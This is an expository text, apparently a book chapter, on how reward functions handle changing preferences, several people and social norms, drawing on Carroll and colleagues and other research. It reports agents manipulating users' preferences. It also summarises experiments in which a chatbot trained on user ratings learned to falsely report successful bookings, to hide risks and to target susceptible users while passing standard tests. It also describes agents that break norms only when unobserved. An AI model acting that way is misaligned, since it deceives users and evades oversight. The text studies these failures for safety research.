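With a horizon of one step, doing nothing earns a total reward of 10 and converting Bob earns −100. With two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. Conversion is better with three steps, earning 100 against 30, and with ten, earning 800 against 100. If the agent runs forever and discounts later rewards, converting Bob is optimal once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55. This outcome can arise without any designer intending it, because Bob's susceptibility is part of the transition function and an optimal policy exploits it as it would a short cut.

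Bob's first score may understate how much he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, but lowering it would not settle the matter. If he gave the first step a score low enough to prevent it over any horizon, converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and original Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob.

That assumption can lead an agent to do what nobody wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, and the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. If the agent never influences the person, it earns 50 points over ten steps. But if it influences the person nine times and then stops, it earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed person gives higher scores to both actions.

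### Why a bigger state does not help

When a cleaner remembered being bumped, or drivers remembered how a car behaved, the designer could restore the MDP by adding the missing fact to the state. A designer can add Bob's cognitive state in the same way, but the reward function then needs a number for showing conspiracy content to original Bob. Bob would give −100 before seeing the content and 100 afterwards. The larger state lets the agent distinguish the two Bobs, but the designer must still choose whose judgement sets the reward. Using whatever Bob thinks at the time, which is the obvious choice, leads the agent to convert him.

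Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole runs can be turned into an ordinary MDP. The designer puts the full history in the state and gives the agent its entire score at the end. An MDP can therefore represent any answer to whose evaluation counts, but it provides no basis for choosing between them.

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. When she is tired, Diana does not want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Someone who thinks the agent should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone cannot express this in an objective that depends only on the scores and the transition function.

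If each person had a single true reward function, it could distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain it. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot show which of a person's choices are mistakes. The alternative is to consult the person when they are fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody reaches that state.

### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. Two more examples show the differences. In one, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He pursues this only if his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10.

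The other example is clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives 3 points for a news story and 4 for clickbait, but a single piece of clickbait permanently disillusions them, after which they give 1 point for news and 0 for clickbait. Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction. The table gives the optimal behaviour towards original Bob (over three or more steps), ambitious Derek and the trusting reader.

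| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
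| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | A version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

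Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to maximising real-time reward, because they count clicks as they occur. An agent can change people's preferences without persuading them. In a version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues describe, people come to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys delivering onions can collect more reward than someone who enjoys delivering plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until its partner gives up on them and comes to enjoy delivering onions.

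Final reward gives the agent even more freedom. Under this objective, the agent converts Bob with a horizon of only one step, because the converted Bob assigns a reward of 100, while the Bob who results from inaction assigns 10. Standard training from human ratings resembles this objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

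Initial reward can give the agent a reason to change people, even though their later opinions don't count. If the agent first meets Bob after somebody else has converted him, it keeps him converted, and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The agent can also move people away from the preferences it is serving. While ambitious, Derek gives the highest score to a life as a poet, so the agent leads him into one and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. The reader gets endless clickbait because the agent keeps scoring it at 4 points, as the reader would have when trusting, even after the reader has lost that trust.

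The natural shifts objective avoids lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the agent. Derek and the reader would not have changed on their own, so for them it gives the same result as the initial reward objective. A privileged reward function works if the designer chooses well, but choosing ambitious Derek's reward function makes him a poet too.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD handle all three examples acceptably, but only by doing nothing. ParetoUD first rules out every policy that some version of the person considers worse than inaction:

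$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

From the remaining policies, it picks one that no alternative improves on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This sometimes allows the agent to influence people. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. But an objection from a single version is enough to block an action, so tired Diana stays on the couch.

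These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The two cautious objectives also need a meaningful way for the agent to do nothing, but a recommender always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that counting showing news as inaction is somewhat arbitrary. If showing clickbait counted as inaction instead, the constrained objective would require the agent to disillusion the reader, because the reader would have become disillusioned anyway.

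### Horizon length

An agent that looks only one step ahead leaves original Bob alone, which suggests keeping agents short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues prove a supporting result for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy under real-time reward causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The initial loss only affects how long that horizon must be. If original Bob scored conversion at −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would become optimal at a horizon of 113 steps instead of three.

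But in the clickbait example, a longer horizon makes the agent delay clickbait. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the 4 points immediately and then gets 1 point a step, or 13 over ten steps. An agent that plans all ten steps shows news until the end and gets 31. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence possible. A recommender that stops using clickbait because it loses readers may learn to keep them by getting them into a habit.

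It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose each video separately, by how much it is predicted to add to the length of the whole session. That prediction reflects what the system will recommend later, even though the choice looks short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues point out that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that long-horizon planning would have found.

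### Learning to find susceptible users

Researchers first found trained agents learning such strategies in recommender systems (Carroll et al., 2022; Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). The 2022 experiments used simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had only one or two turns in each conversation. It had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

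In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation made those who tried it happier and more generous with their ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and, in conversations resembling therapy, to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

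Williams and colleagues accept that most people would not reward a therapist for this, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Most of the descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on these traits being implied.

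A small calculation shows why it can be enough for 2% of users to be susceptible. Suppose good advice earns an average rating of 0.8 from most users and 0.2 from susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from susceptible ones. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.788, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.116. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users averages 0.802. The gain over good advice for everyone is tiny, but nothing in the ratings offsets it, and it would shrink but stay positive if the minority were smaller.

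Tests that average over users also miss the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original's. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

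These users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. The experiments therefore show that the chatbot learns to exploit a weakness in users' feedback if one exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. Users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, so the targeting result is not a clear case of changed preferences. The booking task, where the chatbot gave users false beliefs, fits the DR-MDP better because $\theta$ includes beliefs. In trials with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence over months.

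### Effects on real people

Experiments have also measured how algorithms affect real people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two from Facebook. In one, with 689,003 people, changing what an algorithm showed them shifted the emotions they expressed, even without persuasive content. In the other, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

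Both experiments show that a platform can change people, but neither tested an agent that learns from feedback what works on each user. An average can also hide a susceptible minority. If 2% of people shifted their opinion by 50 points and nobody else changed theirs, the average shift would be 1 point.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that persuasion spread over many conversations is harder to detect than manipulation within one, and call for studies that track users' beliefs, habits and well-being over long periods. They also point out that people in controlled trials who know that researchers are recording their conversations may not use a chatbot as they normally would.

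### A budget for influence

If agents cannot avoid influencing people, designers could limit how much they do it. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If $d$ measures the distance between the two, the gap at time $t$ and the limits on it are

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

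$B$ is a budget for the whole run, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step. The baseline need not be inaction; for an AI tutor, it could be what a human tutor would do. With a budget of zero, the proposal is close to Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective, and a larger budget gives the agent more freedom to be useful.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to control how fast preferences change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the whole gap from the baseline. The cap therefore allows a sudden shift that stays below it and forbids a gradual one that ends above it. A limit on speed would apply to the increase in $\Delta$ from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so if an agent was equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right, the two effects could cancel and use none of the budget. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

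A more basic problem is that a budget limits the amount of influence but not its direction. Bob and Diana change by the same amount, so any budget that protects Bob also stops the trainer from helping Diana. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this when they write that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction. They leave open the size of the budget, the distance measure and the baseline, and nobody can observe $\theta$ directly.

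The budget is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another, which does distinguish the two cases, requires that the agent not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. Converting Bob to false conspiracy theories violates this constraint, while getting Diana off the couch does not. The constraint works because it takes into account whether Bob's new beliefs are true, which the scores don't include. It doesn't help with Derek, who need not be wrong about any fact. A constraint that the person should approve of the outcome at the end does not protect Bob, since he approves once he has been converted.

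### Building agents that know little about people

A more drastic response is to build capable systems that model people as little as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more practical research on doing without human models, though they did not claim that using them is always a mistake. Most concrete proposals for safe AI, including assistance games, include a human model.

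Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns checking an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and experts think the design looks good. If the system knows nothing about what impresses experts, the design probably looks good because it is good, but if the system has learned what people approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone. Suppose one design in ten is good, and that all good designs and one in ten bad designs look good. A design that looks good then has a 53% chance of being good. If the system can make any design look good, the experts' approval is no evidence of quality, and the chance falls back to 10%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

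The argument assumes that a system can learn what people approve of only through a human model, which is doubtful if its training uses their approval. A recommender can learn to use clickbait by counting clicks, without modelling why people click. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that if engineers keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the system, they gradually select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises for approval directly, which seems right when engineers make only a few adjustments.

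Another premise is that mistakes in building the system are more dangerous if it has a lot of information about people. A sign error in a system designed to pursue human values could make it pursue the opposite of what people want, whereas the same bug in a system that solves puzzles would only make it bad at puzzles. A system with a good model of human psychology is also closer to one that manipulates people, and a system designed to pursue human values gives extortionists something to threaten. The premise is plausible for the very worst outcomes, but some accidents happen because a system has too little information about people, as when a self-driving car fails to anticipate a pedestrian.

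Kumar and Garrabrant's remaining reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious and able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

They also describe three difficulties. First, it is unclear how people would use a system that only proves theorems or designs materials to bring about a better future. Second, most useful tasks, such as designing a transport network, are to some extent about people, and even a set of puzzles carries information about whoever wrote it. Third, modelling people may be the best way to perform well. The third difficulty looks decisive for agents that work among people, since Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that, under certain conditions, a general enough agent has a model of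 people anyway.

Avoiding human models also conflicts with the other remedies. An agent can keep its influence within a budget only if it or its designers can predict how the person would develop with and without the agent, which requires a good model of the person. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). If people supervise how a system reasons, the system is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them, so a strict ban on human models would rule out a kind of oversight that could make the system much safer.

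The proposal is more practical for systems that never need to deal with people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in an artificially generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Since then, the leading agents have been built on language models, which learn from human text, and developers use the same models to prove theorems and talk to customers. Garrabrant later guessed that the idea failed to catch on mainly because the essay offered no viable alternative.

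## Several people, social norms and third parties

Even one person's preferences can conflict over time, and most agents affect several people at once. A delivery robot works for a parcel's sender and recipient, and it shares the corridor with people who have no interest in the parcel. Its reward function produces one number per step, so the designer has to decide how much each person counts.

### Adding up preferences

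The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out its premises. Each person's preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking uncertain prospects by expected utility, and so must the agent's. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the agent must be indifferent too. Everyone must also assign the same probabilities to outcomes. The agent's value for a prospect $p$ is then

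$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p),$$

with weights $w_i$ that stay the same in every state. The theorem leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, on the grounds that someone who did not know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

Adding up people's benefits ignores how they are distributed. If two people equally want their parcel delivered first, the expected total is the same whether the robot tosses a coin or always serves the same person first. Designers can choose other criteria, but *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) warns that standard methods such as Q-learning don't work for all of them, because values may no longer satisfy a Bellman equation.

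The utilities also have no common unit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that a number such as a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Suppose Ana gains 1 if the robot cleans the kitchen first, and Ben gains 2 if it starts with the study. Comparing these gains, the robot should start with the study. If all of Ana's utilities were multiplied by three, the robot should start with the kitchen instead, even though her preferences would be exactly the same.

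Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 allows comparisons between people only by assuming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is equally important for everyone, even if one person could lose an afternoon and another could lose a leg. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that some comparisons are reasonable, such as judging that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But it argues that these comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory cannot provide.

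People also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose an office assistant asks Ana and Ben to rate three lunches from 0 to 1 and orders the one with the highest total.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Pizza | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Sandwiches | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If both are honest, they get Thai food. Ben can get pizza by rating Thai at 0. But if Ana has the same idea and rates pizza at 0, Thai and pizza each total 1.0, and the assistant orders sandwiches, which both like least. Training a language model on many raters' pooled comparisons has a similar weakness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that such training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their position in each voter's ranking. Voters can manipulate it by ranking a strong rival last.

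### People who differ in patience

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two people, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. If both would receive the same reward, delaying it from step $t$ to step $t+1$ multiplies its combined value by

$$\frac{0.9^{t+1}+0.5^{t+1}}{0.9^{t}+0.5^{t}}.$$

This combined discount is 0.70 for the first step, 0.76 for the second and 0.88 for the sixth. It approaches 0.9, because rewards in the distant future are worth almost nothing to the impatient person. No single discount factor reproduces this pattern.

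Pitis shows that an agent that starts the calculation afresh at every step can keep putting off its own plan. The agent serves two objectives, which could belong to two people. One gives a reward of 0.3 for each step the agent works and has a discount factor of 0.9, while the other gives 0.5 for each step it plays and has a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3 and playing forever is worth 1. The best plan, worth 3.2, is to play once and then work forever, so the agent plays at the first step and intends to work from the second. At the second step it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever.

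Pitis adds a requirement of dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises. The agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. With this requirement, and under mild technical conditions, no reward function that depends only on the present state and action can combine the preferences of people with different discount factors.

The agent can avoid this problem by multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor after every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing for one more step before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The reward now depends on history, but adding each person's current weight to the state makes the problem an MDP again.

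This is consistent but disadvantages the impatient person, whose share of the weight falls from a half to under 3% after six steps. It also keeps the agent acting on the preferences people had at the start. Pitis therefore suggests gradually moving the weights back towards people's current preferences and accepting a little inconsistency.

Memory matters even if both people always receive the same reward. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe two hotel owners who each earn \$3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each pays \$1 million once and earns \$6 million a year afterwards. The patient owner, whose discount factor is 2/3, would expand immediately, while the impatient one, whose discount factor is 1/3, never would. Their combined discounted value is \$13 million if they expand immediately, \$13.5 million if they never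 do, and \$14.1 million if they wait exactly two years.

The hotel is in the same state throughout those two years, so an agent acting for the owners has to count the years. An agent without memory could instead expand at random, for example with probability 1/4 each year, which is worth \$13.7 million. Bahmani and colleagues proved that finding a good policy without memory is NP-hard, whereas an agent that counts steps can usually find the best policy efficiently.

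### What a single reward function can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the limits of Markov rewards, which do not depend on earlier history. For example, such rewards cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Social conventions often have this form. Suppose a robot patrols two corridors in turn, and people can predict it if it keeps left in both or keeps right in both. Its return is the sum of what it earns in each corridor, so

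$$V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}) = V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left}).$$

The two consistent policies therefore cannot both be better than the two inconsistent ones. The designer can fix this by including in the state which side the robot last used. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that some other ways of specifying goals can express this kind of ordering directly. One is temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test for whether a given task in a given environment has a suitable Markov reward.

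Differences in patience are a problem because they can violate the last of the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The fifth applies when the same experience comes before either of two futures, and it requires the difference in value between the futures to shrink by a factor that depends only on that experience. For the two people above, a step of delay multiplies the difference by 0.9 if the futures differ only for the patient person and by 0.5 if they differ only for the impatient one, so no single factor fits both cases.

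### People the reward function leaves out

A weighted sum includes everyone the designer thought of, but it can leave out other people. Suppose the delivery robot can save 2 points by leaving its trolley in front of a neighbour's door. If the reward function leaves out the neighbour, the robot will block the door for any saving, however small, because the harm does not reduce its reward. Researchers call the blocked door a negative side effect. Penalties for particular side effects help only with those the designer foresaw.

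Some proposals instead make the agent value what other people will still be able to do. Let $P_i(g)$ be the probability that bystander $i$ will have goal $g$, and let $V_i^g(s)$ be how well they could pursue it from state $s$. The agent's reward for finishing in state $s$ then includes

$$\alpha \sum_i \sum_g P_i(g)\,V_i^g(s).$$

Suppose the neighbour is equally likely to stay in or go out, and the trolley reduces the value of going out from 10 to 4. Leaving it there reduces the neighbour's expected value by 3. With $\alpha = 1$ the robot moves the trolley, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ it does not.

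The designer only needs to know what the neighbour might want, not what they actually want. But choosing $\alpha$ means making another comparison between people, and the formula also leads the agent to protect options that nobody should protect, such as a thief's way out. If the agent is rewarded for creating options, it may prop open every door in the building. The designer could instead penalise the agent only for leaving people with fewer options than they would have had if it had done nothing, but then it has no reason to warn anyone about a wet floor.

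### Contracts with gaps

Human couriers rarely block doors, although their contracts may specify no more about neighbours than the robot's reward function does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every situation, but economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can seldom write one. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

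Some gaps in contracts arise because the drafters did not foresee an event or did not think it worth the effort to cover. Others concern facts that a court could not verify. Drafters also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each in reward design. For example, a term that no court could enforce corresponds to a reward that no one knows how to teach. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

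Contracts are incomplete, but they work because culture and law supply the missing terms. A courier who finds someone injured in the corridor will stop to help, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A robot that has only its reward function will go around the person, or run them over if that is quicker and carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build agents that can fill such gaps as people do. Since they wrote, language models have learned a great deal about customs and law from text, so a current agent can often tell what a contract implies, though whether it acts on this knowledge depends on its training.

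### Norms that change

An agent that learns today's norms may hold people back when those norms change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. $V$ stands for a user's values, $M$ for the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ for the values that best fit current social conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, the model is

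$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w$. If $E$ moves by $v$ at each step, the user eventually follows at a constant distance of

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big).$$

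With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a user without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ increases the lag to 0.5 if it updates slowly ($\lambda = 0.05$), but only to 0.14 if it updates quickly ($\lambda = 0.5$). Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and favour assistants that adapt. The user may not notice the problem, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both differ from everyone else.

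The model gives people lower utility for departing from $E$, so it would penalise anyone who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary and say they make no ethical claims.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that agents should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and norms, so preferences are evidence of what matters. Developers already use them this way to some extent, since raters comparing two chatbot replies usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy. Even if most users enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, copyright holders might still deserve a veto.

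The paper proposes that agents follow standards suited to their role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant does not assume it knows exactly what its user wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others on the user's behalf.

The paper argues, partly on practical grounds, that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. Maximising humanity's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and developers who answer to investors and governments have no incentive to build an impartial agent to do this. People are also more likely to agree on a few rules than on how to weigh everyone's interests. Where they cannot agree, they can use separate agents, as long as these do little harm to others. More recently,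 *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) has taken up the criticism of preferences as a target.

Negotiation, like a reward function, can leave people out. The neighbour with the blocked door may not take part, or may have little bargaining power. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that fair agreement would require new institutions, and it favours standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Such standards would protect the neighbour better, but judging what the neighbour could reasonably reject still requires an estimate of their interests.

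### Standards as rewards or constraints

A defender of the framework can reply that designers can write any negotiated standard as another reward or as a constraint. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, keeps the agent's mission in the reward function and uses norms to constrain how the agent pursues it.

To test the reply, suppose people agree that a delivery robot may cut in front of them at most five times per trip. The robot has three possible policies.

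| Policy | Reward per trip | Times it cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 |
| Careful | 0 | 0 |

The designer might subtract a penalty each time the robot cuts in. The moderate policy beats the careful one only if the penalty is below 0.8, and beats the fast one only if it is above 1.2, so no penalty makes it the best policy. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that, in general, changing the weights in a weighted sum like this can reach only the trade-offs on the convex hull, roughly the outer edge of what is achievable.

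Limiting the average number of cut-ins does not select the moderate policy either. The robot can toss a coin to choose between the fast and careful policies. This averages five cut-ins and earns 5 points, but breaks the agreement on half its trips. No penalty makes the coin toss the only best policy, because a penalty of 1 makes the fast and careful policies equally good and any other penalty favours one of them.

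Bowling and colleagues showed that such constraints can violate two of their axioms, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third one never reverses the preference between them. Here the limit rules out the fast policy in favour of the careful one. But if the robot stays parked on every other trip under either policy, the fast policy averages five cut-ins, so it meets the limit and becomes the preferred one. The reply succeeds in this case, but only if the designer adds a running count of cut-ins to the state and removes the option of cutting in a sixth time.

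Some standards should never give way to convenience. If a breach loses 100 points and each task earns 1, an agent will commit the breach to complete 101 tasks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the weight on such a standard may have to grow without limit as the number of tasks increases. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises violations and only then maximises reward. But if blocking somebody is a violation and every trip risks it, a robot with this ordering will never leave its charger. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that a fixed ranking gives reasons the same relative importance in every situation. For example, keeping a secret usually matters more than answering a question, but not when a doctor asks what a poisoned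 child swallowed.

The designer could let the reward depend on the context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that an agent maximising its total reward across contexts would then gain by steering people towards the more rewarding ones. If easy requests earn 10 points and hard ones 6, the assistant has a reason to talk users into making easier requests. The paper proposes an agent that has no preference between runs with different sequences of contexts. This violates completeness, another of Bowling and colleagues' axioms.

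Even if a reward function expresses a standard perfectly, training may not produce an agent that always follows it. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that an agent trained on scored behaviour learns to treat a norm violation as something penalised only if somebody notices. An agent that never discloses private messages and one that discloses them only when nobody is checking can behave identically whenever training scores them, and so get the same scores. Baum and colleagues do not claim to know which agent training produces. They recommend making violations impossible, for example by giving the agent no access to the messages.

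People who negotiate a standard will want to revise it. The designer can put the neighbour's right to refuse the trolley into the transition function, as with the cleaner's behaviour. But Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, warn that such judgements can then be hard to change separately. If the neighbour later agrees to allow the trolley in the mornings, somebody has to work out which transition probabilities to change.
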